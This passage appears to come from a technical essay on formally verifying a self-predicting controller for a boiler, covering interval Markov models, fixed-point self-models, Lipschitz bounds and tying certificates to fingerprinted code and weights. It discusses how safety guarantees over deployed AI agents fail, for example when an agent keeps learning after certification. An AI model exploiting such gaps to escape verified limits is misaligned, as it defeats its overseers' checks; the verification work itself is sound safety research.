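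Sampling also cannot show whether a transition that never appears in the data is impossible or merely rare, so the transition's upper limit stays above zero. An opponent can then give disaster a tiny probability at every step, which makes it certain over unlimited time. The guaranteed probability that "the boiler never bursts" can therefore fall to 0 however safe the boiler is, although a guarantee for the first year can still be useful. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the enlarged boxes worsen the problem because they can include transitions absent from the data.

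None of these benchmarks has a controller that reads a forecast of itself, but the method should extend to one if the forecast is added as a coordinate of the state. The damped controller has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, so if the verifier divides the forecasts into cells 0.01 wide, measuring the response at the centre of a cell gives the response anywhere in that cell to within 0.004, apart from sampling error. The contrarian has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at 0.5, so the verifier has to allow every response from 0 to 1 in the cell that contains the jump.

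### When a fixed-point self-model is sound

A verifier may still prefer a fixed point, because it can give a much tighter bound than a list of everything the agent might do. It then has to show that the self-model is a sound abstraction. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition as

f # a ⪯ a # g,

where f is one step of the real system, a replaces a real state with its simplified descriptions, g is one step of the model, and # means "followed by". If we let the real system take a step and then simplify the result, we must get something that the model also allows when we simplify first and then let the model take the step. A self-model therefore has to include everything the deployed agent can do next.

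This is impossible if the self-model leaves out a fixed point that the agent might be at. The conformer's self-model therefore has to include 0, 0.5 and 1. The valve never opens at 0, so the verifier can't certify the boiler unless something else, such as a delay and a correct start, rules that case out. A proof that there is only one fixed point removes the difficulty, as it does for the damped controller.

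The self-model also has to allow for slightly wrong forecasts. Suppose the verifier knows only that the damped controller's map multiplies distances by at most 0.8, that its fixed point is 0.5, and that the residual is at most 0.001. The forecast is then within 0.005 of the fixed point and the behaviour within 0.004, so the self-model must be the interval from 0.496 to 0.504. At the lower end, the probability of ten shut minutes is 0.00106, just over the limit. If the forecasting program reduces the residual to 0.0002, the interval runs from 0.4992 to 0.5008, the probability falls to 0.00099, and the boiler passes. The contrarian jumps at 0.5, so no small margin is enough for it.

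Finally, F has to describe the program that is running. The verifier can record a digital fingerprint of the controller's code, its network weights and the forecasting program, and the boiler can be set not to start if any of them has changed. The verifier also has to test the random number generator and confirm that the controller reads the intended forecast. An agent that keeps learning after deployment changes its own F, so its certificate is valid only until the next update, unless the verifier has proved the bound for every version the learning could produce.
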